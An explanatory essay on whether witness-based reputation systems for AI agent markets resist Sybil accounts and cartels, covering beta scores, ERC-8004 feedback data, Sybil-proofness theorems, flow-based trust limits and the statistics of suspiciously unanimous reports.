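# Does witness-based reputation resist collusion when the witnesses are AI agents or cartels?

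## How witness reports become a reputation

A reputation system gathers reports about how a person, firm or program behaved in past dealings and combines them into a score that strangers can check before dealing with them. eBay's seller ratings are a familiar example. The subject is the party being judged. A witness is anyone who has dealt with the subject, or claims to have, and reports on its conduct. The relying party is anyone who reads the score and decides whether to deal with the subject.

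The relying party asks witnesses about their experience with the subject because it has little else to go on. Contracts offer limited protection. Jøsang and Ismail (2002) observe in *The Beta Reputation System* that online traders often cannot tell which jurisdiction applies, and that legal action often costs more than the contract is worth. Passwords and digital certificates show who the subject is, but Yu and Singh (2002) argue in *An Evidential Model of Distributed Reputation Management* that knowing a stranger's identity gives you no reason to think it will act in your interest. Collecting witness reports also gives the subject a reason to behave well if it expects its current customers to talk to future ones.

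### From one deal to a score

Suppose a program that buys translations for a publisher tries a new seller, and the text comes back late and full of errors. The buyer files a report of one bad deal. Some weeks later another buyer, which has never used this seller, looks it up and finds ten honest reports, four good and six bad. Jøsang and Ismail's beta score turns such counts into a number between 0 and 1:

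score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

For the translation seller, that gives 5/12, or 0.42. The buyer has to choose its own minimum score, and if it chooses 0.7, this seller loses the job.

The added 1 and 2 come from assuming that the seller has a fixed but unknown chance *p* of doing a good job, and that every value of *p* is equally likely before any reports arrive. Once the reports are in, the probabilities for *p* follow a beta distribution with parameters good + 1 and bad + 1, and the score is its mean. A seller with no reports therefore scores 0.5. In Jøsang and Ismail's example, seven good outcomes and one bad give a score of 0.8 rather than the raw proportion of 0.875, because eight deals are still little evidence.

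The scheme lets a witness split a report between good and bad, and it can give more weight to large deals, recent reports and reports from well-regarded agents. In its basic form, it combines witnesses by adding their counts. Jøsang and Ismail note that independence "must be assumed" for this, and give the example that nobody should count the same feedback twice. But independence requires much more than that. Once you know the subject's true conduct, one witness's report must not help you predict another's, and adding the counts does not test whether this holds.

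### False praise and false blame

Anyone who can file reports can push the score up or down. If the translation seller arranges 20 false good reports, it has 24 good and 6 bad, and its score rises from 0.42 to 25/32, or 0.78. This false praise lifts the seller above the bar of 0.7 even though its work hasn't improved. False blame can lower a competitor's score in the same way. A competitor with 6 good reports and 4 bad scores 0.58, and 20 false bad reports reduce that to 0.22. The competitor can escape the low score by returning under a new name, but it then loses its good reports too.

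How many lies does it take? For a subject with *g* good reports out of *n*, reaching a bar *t* by false praise requires *k* extra good reports, where

k ≥ [t(n + 2) − (g + 1)] / (1 − t)

For the translation seller and a bar of 0.7 this comes to 12, so the order of 20 was more than enough. If there had been a hundred honest reports in the same proportion, 40 good and 60 bad, the seller would have needed 102 false ones. A large number of honest reports is a real defence, because the number of false reports needed rises roughly in proportion to it.

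Letting old reports fade weakens that defence. Jøsang and Ismail multiply the running totals by a factor between 0 and 1 each time a new report comes in, so that the score tracks changes in a subject's behaviour. With a factor of 0.9 and the seller's starting totals of 4 and 6, a burst of 20 false good reports now lifts the score to 0.86, because each false report also reduces the weight of the earlier honest ones.

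Both attacks predate AI agents by decades. Jøsang and Ismail recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for US$135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by rating each other favourably and making some honest sales first. The buyer, who had no warning from the ratings, became suspicious and pulled out just before paying.

### The early models

Computer scientists developed witness reputation systems for software agents in the early 2000s, when they expected such agents to act for people and firms in open networks with no central authority. In Yu and Singh's model, an agent that knows nothing about a subject asks its neighbours. Those who have dealt with the subject give a rating, and the others refer the agent to somebody else. The agent follows these referrals for up to six steps and collects the testimonies. Witnesses may report only their own direct experience, so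 that repeated rumours are not counted as new evidence.

Yu and Singh combine testimonies with Dempster-Shafer theory, which treats uncertainty separately from disbelief. Each witness divides a total of 1 among "trustworthy", "untrustworthy" and "cannot tell". If one witness puts 0.8 on "trustworthy" and 0.2 on "cannot tell", and another puts 0.9 and 0.1, the combined result is 0.98 on "trustworthy" and 0.02 on "cannot tell". The agent deals with the subject if belief in its trustworthiness exceeds belief in its untrustworthiness by a set margin. This method improves on the beta score by distinguishing a newcomer, with everything on "cannot tell", from a subject with a mixed record. The beta formula can give both a score of 0.5.

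This calculus depends even more than the beta score on witnesses being independent. When no witness dissents, it multiplies their doubts (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02). Three accounts that each assign 0.8 to "trustworthy" therefore leave a doubt of 0.008, even if one person wrote all three reports.

Sabater and Sierra's *REGRET* model takes in the social dimension of agents and a hierarchy of reputations, in which an agent's overall reputation is built from its reputations in narrower matters. *FIRE*, by Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2004), uses witnesses as one source among four. The thesis that develops FIRE, *Trust and reputation in open multi-agent systems*, lists the sources as direct experience, role-based relationships between the agents, witness reports, and certified references from third parties. It also adds a model of how credible each reporter is, an early case of weighting witnesses by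 past accuracy. A relying party using FIRE can often reach some judgement when one source is empty, but if it has no direct experience of the subject and no relationship to it, it must rely on what others report.

### AI agents that trade with strangers

Parts of the network those researchers imagined are now being built. AI agents can already find, message and pay one another through common protocols, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) notes that existing protocols standardise communication without establishing whether an unknown agent deserves trust. One proposed remedy is a public registry of agents with feedback from their clients, such as the one specified in ERC-8004, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain. According to *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), such registries help a counterparty decide whether to recognise, trust or challenge an agent.

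The proposals rely on more than client feedback. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* describes tiers of trust that rise with the value at risk. Low-risk tasks rely on client reputation, while high-risk tasks use financial stakes, cryptographic proofs or hardware attestation. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), which deals with the risks of many interacting agents, sets a stricter standard by calling for reputation that withstands fake identities and manipulation. It also calls for separate tools to detect collusion, for example by searching the transaction network for circular payments.

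The fullest comparison with the alternatives comes from Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (the title is short for "systematization of knowledge"), a survey of the infrastructure for economies of AI agents. It covers twelve current systems and standards, five families of reusable mechanisms and four classical baselines. "Witness-based reputation" is one of the baselines, with REGRET and FIRE among its members. Most of the alternatives require the relying party to trust something other than a witness:

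| What the relying party consults | What it learns | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Witness reports | How past deals went, by the witnesses' account | Witnesses report honestly |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The output satisfies a stated mathematical relation | The relation captures what the parties agreed |
| Hardware attestation | Known code produced the output | The hardware and its keys are sound |
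| Challenge period | Nobody successfully disputed the claim in time | An honest, funded challenger is watching |
| Jury with money at stake | How the jurors ruled | Jurors take part and no coalition captures them |

These are only partly substitutes. Sun and colleagues divide an agent's task into six stages, from discovery of a provider to the settling of disputes, and reputation is mainly useful in discovery, before there is any output to prove things about. Proofs also need a condition that a machine can check, such as "the file contains these numbers in ascending order", whereas somebody has to judge whether a translation reads well. The alternatives also fall short in practice, since none of the twelve systems earned full marks for establishing that accepted work met the agreed terms.

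Sun and colleagues also criticize witness reputation. They note that FIRE can authenticate who signed a reference, but the accuracy of its claims about the deal still depends on honest reporting. Against fake accounts, they say, this class of systems can limit the value of each alias under certain assumptions, but it doesn't bound the combined effect of all the aliases, which is what the seller with 20 false reports relies on.

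### Three sources of the same twenty reports

Those 20 false reports could come about in quite different ways, and the score comes out at 0.78 in every case.

The seller may own all 20 accounts. Security researchers use the term Sybil identities for accounts that one party controls but presents as separate witnesses. If the relying party detected this and counted the accounts as a single witness, the score would fall back to 6/13, or 0.46, but detecting it is difficult. Under *AIREP* (2026), a proposed protocol for recording evidence about AI decisions, a separate cryptographic key is not enough to make a witness independent, because one actor can hold several keys. The verifier must also accept the identities as distinct and have an explicit policy that treats the witness as independent.

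Alternatively, 20 separate firms may each file a false report, for money or for a favour in return. Like the two men with the painting, they form a cartel. Perfect identity checks would not stop them, since every firm is who it claims to be. Defences against Sybil identities do not automatically work against cartels. For example, some auctions guarantee, under certain conditions, that a bidder cannot gain by bidding under several names. Sun and colleagues point out that this guarantee covers only one economic participant and all its aliases, so coordination between two real bidders needs a separate bound.

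Witnesses can also give false reports without lying. Suppose a seller's translations read fluently but get facts wrong, and 20 buyers all check them with the same language model, which misses the errors every time. This is shared honest error rather than collusion, so there is no bribe to trace, and a penalty for lying doesn't deter buyers who believe their reports are true. Sun and colleagues provide related evidence from AI evaluators, which judge finished work rather than report on a trading partner. They had models rate 120 answers that people had already scored for helpfulness. One model, Qwen3.5 9B, approved 19 of the 72 answers whose human scores fell below the required standard. Also requiring approval from Gemma 4 E4B, a model from another developer, removed only two of those approvals, both because Gemma returned no usable vote. Gemma approved the other 17. Some of this agreement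 may be leniency rather than a shared blind spot, since several of the models tested approved more than half of the substandard answers. Sun and colleagues say that separating the two would take a further comparison.

### The case for many unlike witnesses

Even granting all of this, there is a good case for witness reputation. The number of false reports an attacker needs grows with the number of honest ones. If the relying party counts only witnesses that differ in owner, funding, model and source of evidence, the attacker also has to win over each one separately. A payment that tempts a struggling reseller will not tempt a university, and a hidden instruction that works on one model may well fail on another. Witnesses that look at different evidence with different tools should also be less likely to err at the same time. Each added witness therefore raises the cost of the attack without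 raising the profit from cheating one relying party.

A conspiracy is also harder to keep secret when it has more members. If each of 20 conspirators independently keeps quiet with probability 0.95, the chance that all of them do is 0.95^20, or about 0.36. A single defector with messages to show could discredit all 20 reports and the seller. On this argument, a liar must corrupt many dissimilar witnesses, which costs more and is more likely to leak than corrupting a few similar ones.

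The argument assumes that the differences the relying party can see are the ones that matter, and that each conspirator has to be paid and trusted separately. That may be roughly right for a cartel of real firms. But if one owner controls all twenty accounts, the only conspirator is the owner, who needs no bribe, and the chance that the secret holds goes back up from 0.36 to 0.95.

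## Many accounts with one owner

When one owner controls all 20 witnesses, the relying party's main defence is to detect this. Computer scientists studied the problem well before AI agents traded with one another, and their central result is discouraging.

### Why a count of accounts proves nothing

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) is about peer-to-peer networks, where you might store copies of a file on several strangers' machines so that no single bad machine can destroy it. The copies give no protection if the "strangers" are all one machine using different names. Douceur distinguishes entities, the people or machines themselves, from identities, the names they present. Over a network you see only identities. To find out whether two of them belong to different entities, you can ask a trusted authority, run a test yourself, or take the word of others.

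You can test for yourself whether accounts have different owners by setting each account a task that one entity could not do twice at the same time, such as a hard computational puzzle with a time limit. But the puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can pass as ρ participants (rounded down). If an ordinary phone can solve the puzzle in time, somebody who rents the computing power of a thousand phones gets a thousand identities. The accounts also have to be tested simultaneously, because otherwise the attacker can solve the puzzle for one account after another, without limit.

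Relying on others to vouch for newcomers has similar problems. Suppose you accept any newcomer if *q* identities that you already accept vouch for it. Once an attacker has *q* accepted identities, they can vouch for an unlimited number of new ones. Even an attacker with minimal resources can get several identities accepted if the honest participants run their tests at different times. With 100 honest participants and *q* = 5, it can divide them into 20 groups of five, show each group a different name, and end up with 20 accepted identities.

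These methods work only if all participants have nearly equal resources, everybody tests everybody at once, and the required number of vouchers exceeds the number of corrupt participants in the whole system. Douceur considers this unrealistic for any large network, which leaves the authority. The authority is sometimes easy to overlook. For example, a network that identifies machines by their internet addresses depends on whoever allocates the addresses. Identity standards for AI agents are incomplete. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), lists them among the gaps that hold back other controls.

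If new accounts are free and nobody certifies them, the number of witnesses may only show how many accounts the attacker opened. Charging for each account makes the count somewhat informative again. The translation seller with 4 good reports and 6 bad needed 12 false ones to pass the 0.7 threshold. If each account costs $5, the attack costs $60, which is worth paying for a job that earns $500 in profit but not for one that earns $50. But honest witnesses pay the $5 too, so a high price also leaves fewer honest reports for the false ones to outweigh.

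### A registry where accounts cost almost nothing

The price is close to zero in ERC-8004, the draft standard for a public registry of AI agents and client feedback. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* measured the registry's use on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base. The registry opened on Ethereum on January 29, 2026 and on the other two blockchains a few days later. The paper's data cover all 173,473 agents registered and all 155,300 feedback records posted up to May 13.

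The number of agents is a poor measure of the number of owners. On Ethereum, 1% of the wallets (accounts on the blockchain) held 58.5% of the registered agents, and on Base 1% held 54.9%. Some of these wallets belong to platforms that register agents for other people. Many agents were also inactive. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service.

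Any wallet can leave feedback about any agent, except that the contract rejects feedback from the agent's registered owner or an authorised operator. An owner can get around this by opening a new wallet, sending it a little money for transaction fees, and rating the agent from there.

That first payment is publicly recorded, and the study used it to look for reviewers with a common owner. It identified the wallet that first sent each reviewer money, then traced the funding back from there. If A first funded B, and B first funded C, then B and C belong to A's group. The study merged groups that appeared on more than one chain and excluded funders that were smart contracts (programs on the blockchain). It flagged reviewers that traced back to a shared funder, then recalculated every agent's score without their feedback.

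| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one feedback record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The three chains differ a lot. On Ethereum, most reviewers were flagged, but they wrote less than half of the feedback, and most rated agents still had some feedback after the flagged reviewers' records were removed. BSC had only 76 reviewers. Twenty of them, all linked to one funder, wrote 21,863 records, about three quarters of the chain's feedback. On Base, removing the flagged reviewers' records left almost no feedback.

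The last row of the table is also roughly the price of changing a score. An agent with *n* ratings that average *m* needs

k = n(90 − m) / (100 − 90), rounded up,

extra ratings of 100 to bring its average up to 90. Most agents have so few ratings that one is enough. For example, an agent with two ratings averaging 86 needs 0.8 of a rating, so a single one will do. Among feedback that used a scale of 0 to 100, the median agent on every chain needed just one, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer. At the Base price, the translation seller's 12 false reports would have cost it about three cents.

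A long honest record offers less protection here than it does with the beta score, because the contract accepts ratings as large as 10^38 in either direction and its built-in summary is a plain average. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average down to zero. Limiting ratings to a fixed range would stop this attack but wouldn't do much for the typical agent, which has too few ratings to resist even a modest attack.

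### Does a shared funder mean a shared owner?

Wallets that received their first funds from the same source do not necessarily have the same owner. When people buy cryptocurrency on an exchange and withdraw it to new wallets, the money may come from the exchange's own wallet, so thousands of unrelated customers may share a funder. The study excluded smart contracts as funders but describes no similar exclusion for exchanges. Platforms could cause the same confusion. One account associated with a platform called Nookplot registered 6,975 agents and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses. If a platform like this also pays its users' first transaction fees, those users will look like one owner. Tracing the money back through several wallets makes such mistakes more likely, because unrelated people are more likely to share a distant funder than a direct one.

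The body of the study refers only to "candidate" groups, although its abstract says that the flagged reviewers "exhibit coordinated Sybil behavior". The method can also miss accounts that share an owner, because the owner can avoid detection by withdrawing money separately from several exchanges or by funding wallets through a contract.

Better evidence comes from how some groups behaved. On Base, one operator funded 80 reviewer wallets through a contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 made no transactions afterwards. Fifty-six had the same history: eight transactions, ten ratings in a row, then nothing. They are very unlikely to have been 80 separate customers. The shared-funder test alone would have missed them because it ignores contracts, and the study found them only by tracing the contract's payments back to the operator. On Ethereum, nine wallets with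 a common funder wrote 90 records about three agents, and 88.9% of those records gave a score of 100, which looks like ordinary false praise.

Common control is close to certain in these cases, but much less certain for a flagged reviewer picked at random. The funding data alone isn't enough to determine how many flagged reviewers are strangers who happen to use the same exchange. The figures of 73.5%, 59.2% and 90.6% are best read as the shares of reviewers with a suspicious link, and some of those links are innocent.

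Common control wouldn't prove that somebody was trying to inflate scores, either. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged feedback, the flagged feedback raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum, but lowered it by 9.1 points on BSC and 0.2 on Base. The 20 linked wallets on BSC gave a score of 70 nearly three quarters of the time, which would be an odd choice for someone trying to promote an agent. The study suggests that much of this feedback was automated seeding, in which scripts worked through long lists of agents.

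Many of these records are very unlikely to describe real dealings. Of the 28,592 rated agents on Base, 11,800 had no link to a registration file at the end of the study, so they had no published description of anything to buy. On each chain, more than 98% of the feedback came without proof of payment or a reference to a task. Anyone who treated such feedback as customer experience would be misled, even if nobody had meant to deceive them.

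### The designers' reply

According to the study, the ERC-8004 specification warns that averages over all reviewers are open to Sybil attacks. The function that returns an average won't run unless the caller names the reviewers to include, and it can also restrict the average to one type of feedback. The designers left more complex scoring to outside services and expected some of them to rate the reviewers.

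This is a reasonable reply to the cost figures, because the $0.0027 pays for a change in a number that, according to the specification, people shouldn't rely on. But the relying party must then find a list of trustworthy reviewers, and an agent new to the market doesn't have one. As of May 2026, the services meant to rate reviewers did not exist, and no one had deployed the standard's third registry, intended for independent checks of agents' work, on any of the three chains.

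The study recommends that the standard include a default filter that groups reviewers by funder or certified identity, limits each group's influence, and extends the ban on self-rating to every wallet in the owner's funding group. A limit per funder would make the attack more expensive, but would also treat all the customers of one exchange as one group unless somebody keeps a list of exchanges. Whoever keeps it becomes the kind of authority that Douceur had in mind.

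Some developers have made partial repairs. Nuwa's version restricts ratings to between 0 and 100, and a service called Helixa calculates its own score for agents on Base instead of using the raw average. These changes only help people who use those products. Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026) still describe ERC-8004 as a proposed standard in *AgentValve*, which includes agent registration figures up to October 2026. They warn that the standard's reputation mechanism doesn't limit how much a client can lose by trusting a score.

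### No public score can be Sybil-proof

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that replacing the average with a cleverer formula wouldn't solve the problem, at least for one large class of formulas. They treat a reputation system as a graph, in which each account is a point and each report is an arrow from one account to another. A reputation function takes the graph and gives every account a score. The function is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of arrows, not on the accounts' names. Plain averages and the beta score are both symmetric. They showed that no symmetric function is Sybil-proof, leaving aside trivial ones such as giving everybody the same score.

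The proof works by copying the whole graph. Suppose a seller S ranks below a competitor T. S opens one new account for every account in the market, including T, and has the new accounts file the same reports about one another as the originals did. The market now consists of two identical halves, so a symmetric function must give T and its copy the same score. S owns the copy, so S can now trade under an account that ranks level with T.

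Giving more weight to reviewers who are themselves well reviewed doesn't help, because S has also copied the reviewers and everyone who reviewed them. Doubling the graph may change the scores. For instance, if they are shares of a fixed total, each one will halve. But T and its copy will always have the same score.

This attack would have been affordable on Base. At the median price, filing all 122,798 feedback records a second time would have cost about $330, plus the fees for opening and registering the copied accounts.

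The theorem relies on accounts and reports being free to create, and on the graph being the function's only input. Age checks and deposits both make extra identities harder to obtain. If the function also uses each account's age, S has to wait for its copies to age. If every account needs a deposit, S has to pay for a second market.

The other solution is to give up symmetry and compute the score from the relying party's own position. A publisher looking for a translator would start with the parties it has dealt with itself, then move to those they trust, and so on. S can still copy the entire market, including the publisher, but the publisher starts from its own account, not the copy. No arrow leads from the accounts it trusts into the copied half, so every account there gets a score of zero.

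Cheng and Friedman give conditions under which scores based on paths or flows through the graph are Sybil-proof. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, note that this result covers only certain asymmetric mechanisms, so asymmetry alone isn't enough. Seuken and Parkes (2011) had proved that no mechanism with three particular properties can prevent the most profitable Sybil attacks. Stannat and colleagues show that the proof no longer holds under stricter definitions of the attacker's gain, so whether a mechanism counts as Sybil-proof depends partly on how that gain is measured. They also propose a minimal set of requirements for resisting such attacks.

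A drawback of such scores is that the same seller can have a high score for one buyer and none for another, so it has no single score to display.

### Trust with a limited capacity

The best-known way to compute such a score is maximum flow. Each arrow has a capacity, the amount of trust one party extends to another. The seller's score is the most trust that can flow from the relying party to the seller without exceeding any arrow's capacity.

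Suppose the publisher extends 4 units of trust to buyer A and 2 to buyer B, both honest. A has had a good experience with one of the seller's accounts and extends 2 units to it. B extends 1 unit to another of the seller's accounts. No other honest party trusts any of the seller's accounts. The seller declares 1,000 units of trust among its own accounts.

Trust can reach the seller's accounts only through A's link of 2 or B's link of 1, so at most 3 units can get through. A set of links that separates the two sides is called a cut, and the maximum flow equals the capacity of the smallest cut (the max-flow min-cut theorem). The limit stays at 3 even if the seller goes from 5 accounts to 5,000 and raises the trust between them to a million.

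If the relying party calculates the flow to each account separately, each of the 5,000 accounts could score 3, for a total of 15,000. In their survey, Sun and colleagues pointed out this gap between limiting each alias and limiting all of them together. To close it, the relying party needs to run one calculation in which all the accounts share the same 3 units.

This limit greatly lowers the translation seller's score. If each of the seller's ten honest witnesses carries one full unit of trust from the publisher, their 4 good reports and 6 bad ones count in full, while 5,000 false good reports count for 3 in total. The beta score is then 8/15, or 0.53, which is below the bar of 0.7. Without the limit, it would be above 0.99.

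The assumption about the honest witnesses is demanding, because the calculation gives no weight to a witness that the publisher can't reach through people it trusts, even if that witness is honest. A new buyer with no trading history can't reach anybody, so at first it gets no protection and no information.

The method also works poorly when the liars have earned real trust. Suppose 20 separate firms have each done honest business for years, and each has a link worth 1 unit from honest parties. The cut now has a capacity of 20. If these firms agree to file false good reports, for a payment or a favour, their reports count in full and the seller's score rises to 0.78, as it did with no defence. Maximum flow limits only the influence of accounts that nobody outside the group trusts, and honest parties trust these firms. A single owner could get the same result by trading honestly through 20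 accounts until they had earned the 20 units.

### Using payments in place of reports

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues at Circle Research, 2026) applies the idea to a real market of AI agents. Its data come from x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for a web service as part of the request. The data cover 66.1 million payments between March 23 and August 26, 2026, worth $6.1 million in total, from 162,882 buyers to 50,390 providers on 16 blockchains. The median payment was one cent.

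Anduin treats other buyers as witnesses and uses their payments as testimony instead of written feedback. To rate a provider unfamiliar to a buyer, it finds other buyers who have paid the same providers as that buyer, then looks at where else those other buyers spend their money.

For example, suppose you have paid a provider $4. Two other buyers have paid it $8 and $1, and each has paid the same amount again to a provider you haven't tried. Plain maximum flow gives the new provider a score of 4, because all the trust has to pass through your $4. A looser rule lets each buyer use your $4 separately, which gives 4 + 1 = 5. A third rule, which Ramji and colleagues call amplified flow, pools the two $4 allowances and lets the bigger spender use more than its share, which gives a score of 8.

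An attacker can open any number of buyer accounts and have them pay its own provider without losing the money. But those accounts count only if they also pay providers that the target already uses, and the attacker doesn't get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that under all three rules, an attacker who spends *m* dollars at those providers cannot raise its own provider's score above *m*, however many accounts it opens.

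They tested the rules on 813 buyers, each of whom later paid an established provider for the first time. For each rule, they checked how often it ranked that provider first and calculated the minimum a simulated attacker would have to spend to rank first for all 813 buyers. Together, these buyers had spent $41,331 over 90 days.

| Rule | Ranked the buyer's next provider first | Cost of first place for all 813 buyers |
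|---|---|---|
| Count everyone who paid the provider | 3.7% | $217,539 |
| Count buyers who share a provider with you | 23.2% | $358 |
| Add up what those buyers spent | 12.1% | $0.02 |
| Plain maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 |
| Separate allowance for each buyer | 20.0% | $4,330 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 |

Amplified flow predicted the buyers' choices about as well as the best of the simple rules and cost 23 times as much to manipulate. The $217,539 figure for counting everyone is misleading because it only applies to reaching first place. An attacker could get into the top ten for $848. Plain maximum flow has the strictest guarantee, since a score can never exceed what the buyer itself has spent, but this limit also makes it a poor guide, with several providers tied for 78% of buyers.

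The $8,259 is about 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent, or roughly $10 per buyer. That is a real cost in a market of one-cent payments, but less ambitious attacks cost much less. A place in everyone's top five costs $1,661. First place for just the largest buyer, who had spent $12,612, costs $291, which one successful fraud against that buyer could easily cover. The attacker also receives the services it pays for and may be able to use or resell them.

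The ratings may also fail to measure quality. Ramji and colleagues checked whether a rule predicts which provider a buyer will pay next, and a buyer can pay for a bad translation as easily as for a good one. Repeat business is better evidence of quality, but 51.1% of the buyer–provider pairs had only one payment between them.

The proof assumes that the attacker owns none of the providers the buyer already pays. It also assumes that no honest buyer has paid the attacker's provider, so it doesn't cover a seller that serves most customers well and cheats a few. A cartel of established sellers could violate both assumptions. If the buyer already uses one of its members, the cartel's fake buyers can pay that member and keep the money within the group, so the attack costs little more than transaction fees.

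### Limiting the money at risk

Even a good rating can turn out to be wrong, so Zhang and colleagues limit payments instead. In their protocol, AgentValve, agents extend trust to one another in amounts of money. An agent can pay a provider only if the paths of trust between them have enough unused capacity to cover the payment. A smart contract reserves that capacity so no other payment can use it at the same time. The contract releases the capacity if the buyer reports a good or neutral outcome, and permanently removes it if the buyer reports a bad one.

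In the example, honest agents have two links, each with a capacity of 10, into an attacker's group of accounts. If the unit is a dollar, the attacker can have at most $20 of honest agents' money at risk at any time, whether it runs four accounts or four thousand, because all the payments draw on the same reserved capacity. The limit rises if honest agents extend more trust to the group, so a group of 20 established firms, each trusted by honest agents for $1,000, could put $20,000 at risk.

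Reserving capacity could let a malicious buyer send payments through honest agents and then falsely report bad outcomes, using up trust that honest agents need for their own dealings. AgentValve makes this expensive by requiring the attacker to pay honest providers before it gets any capacity into the honest part of the network. It also limits a path to at most *H* links, so each dollar the attacker has paid to honest agents can destroy at most *H* − 1 dollars of trust between them. With a maximum of four links, $10 in payments could destroy up to $30 of trust.

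Douceur's argument still applies to the protocol. It assumes an initial set of agents, called TrustRoots, that everyone accepts as honest. These agents supply the network's first trust, and a new provider has to pay a fee to get its first link from one of them. If a TrustRoot were corrupt, the guarantee would not hold.

Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on a network built from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026, together with artificial data. Losses stayed within the limit in attacks with up to 10,000 Sybil identities. Approving a common payment cost between $0.04 and $0.21, which is 4 to 21 times the median payment in the x402 data. An agent buying one-cent services would spend far more on protection than on the services, so the protocol makes more sense for larger purchases such as the publisher's translations.

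## What independent witnesses add, and how a hidden cartel cancels it

Suppose the relying party has dealt with the fake accounts, and every report it holds comes from a witness with its own owner. The beta score only counts these reports. To work out how much they should change the relying party's mind about the subject, you can use the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the reports if the subject is good divided by their probability if it is bad.

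### Why independent reports multiply

In a simple model of a market, every subject is either good or bad, and every witness says either "good" or "bad". Honest witnesses say "good" about a good subject with probability 0.9. They also say it about a bad subject with probability 0.3, because bad subjects sometimes do decent work and some witnesses miss the mistakes. One report of "good" therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.3, or 3. By Bayes' rule, the report multiplies the odds that the subject is good by 3, so even odds become 3 to 1, or a 75% probability.

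Now a second witness also says "good". The probability of both reports is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. If the witnesses are independent given the subject's conduct, the first report doesn't change the probability of the second, which is again 0.9 for a good subject and 0.3 for a bad one. The ratios multiply, so *n* independent witnesses who all say "good" give a ratio of 3^n to 1. Five of them give 243 to 1, which raises a 50% probability that the subject is good to 99.6%.

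A report of "bad" has a ratio of 0.1/0.7, or 1/7. The translation seller's ten honest reports, four good and six bad, multiply to 3^4/7^6, or about 1,450 to 1 against the seller. Adding 20 false reports of "good" and treating them as independent changes the result to 2.4 million to 1 in the seller's favour. On the same reports, the beta score only moved from 0.42 to 0.78, because it estimates how often the seller does good work, not which of two types the seller belongs to. Multiplying the ratios draws much stronger conclusions from independent reports than the beta score does, but it also produces much larger errors when the reports aren't independent.

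### A 5% chance of a cartel

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a cartel controls all the witnesses and has every one of them say "good", whatever the subject is like. Suppose also that this chance is the same for good and bad subjects. The likelihood ratio for *n* unanimous reports of "good" becomes

ratio = (0.95 × 0.9^n + 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.3^n + 0.05)

| Unanimous witnesses | Ratio if independent | Ratio with a 5% chance of a cartel | Chance that a cartel is at work, given the reports and even starting odds |
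|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.7 | 8% |
| 3 | 27 | 9.8 | 12% |
| 5 | 243 | 11.7 | 15% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 7.6 | 23% |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 3.3 | 46% |
| 50 | 7 × 10^23 | 1.1 | 95% |

The ratio peaks at five witnesses and then falls. Suppose the subject is bad and four witnesses have called it good. Four honest witnesses would do that less than 1% of the time, so a cartel is now the most likely explanation, and the chance that the fifth witness will also say "good" has risen from about a third to 0.91. That chance is also 0.91 for a good subject, so a fifth "good" report provides almost no evidence about which kind of subject it is. A sixth "good" report is more probable if the subject is bad (0.97 against 0.91), so it should lower your opinion slightly.

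Adding witnesses can't remove this limit. A bad subject receives unanimous praise at least 5% of the time and a good subject at most 100% of the time, so the ratio is at most 1/0.05, or 20. To get odds of 1,000 to 1 from unanimous reports, you have to know that the chance of a cartel is below 0.1%. Reducing that chance from 5% to 1% raises the best achievable ratio from 11.7 to 50.

The ratio falls faster when honest witnesses complain more often about good subjects. If they complain in one report out of ten, 20 honest witnesses would all be satisfied only 12% of the time, so unanimity is suspicious. If they complain in one report out of a hundred, 20 unanimous reports would still give a ratio of 16.5 to 1. A perfect record is therefore much more suspicious in a translator, whose customers argue about style, than in a service that returns the current time.

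### Too good to be true

This calculation follows *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016), which studies what happens when a rare hidden fault affects every measurement at once. Its first example is a Roman pot that came from either Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for British clay is wrong 30% of the time, so the laboratory repeats it. But 1% of pots come from makers who added the element the test detects, and those pots test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. Confidence that the pot is British peaks after five consecutive positive results, and further positives lower it towards 50%.

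The second example is a police line-up, with error rates taken from an experiment in which 48% of witnesses failed to pick out the culprit when he was present. In a fair line-up, witnesses pick an innocent suspect about 13% of the time. Suppose 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, and witnesses then pick him 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty. Starting from even odds, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% when three witnesses all pick the suspect. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

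Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule in the Talmud that a defendant went free if all the judges found him guilty. The rule applied in the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court that tried ordinary capital cases with 23 judges. In their model, the probability of guilt falls as the vote approaches unanimity. They warn that the exact curve is unreliable, partly because the judges talked to one another.

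Repeating a test on a computer has the same limit. Each round of a standard test for prime numbers lets a composite number through at most a quarter of the time, so 64 rounds should reduce the risk to at most 2^−128. But a stray memory error can make the program accept every number. Gunn and colleagues estimate that over a month this makes the real risk more than 2^80 times larger, and running more rounds would not reduce it.

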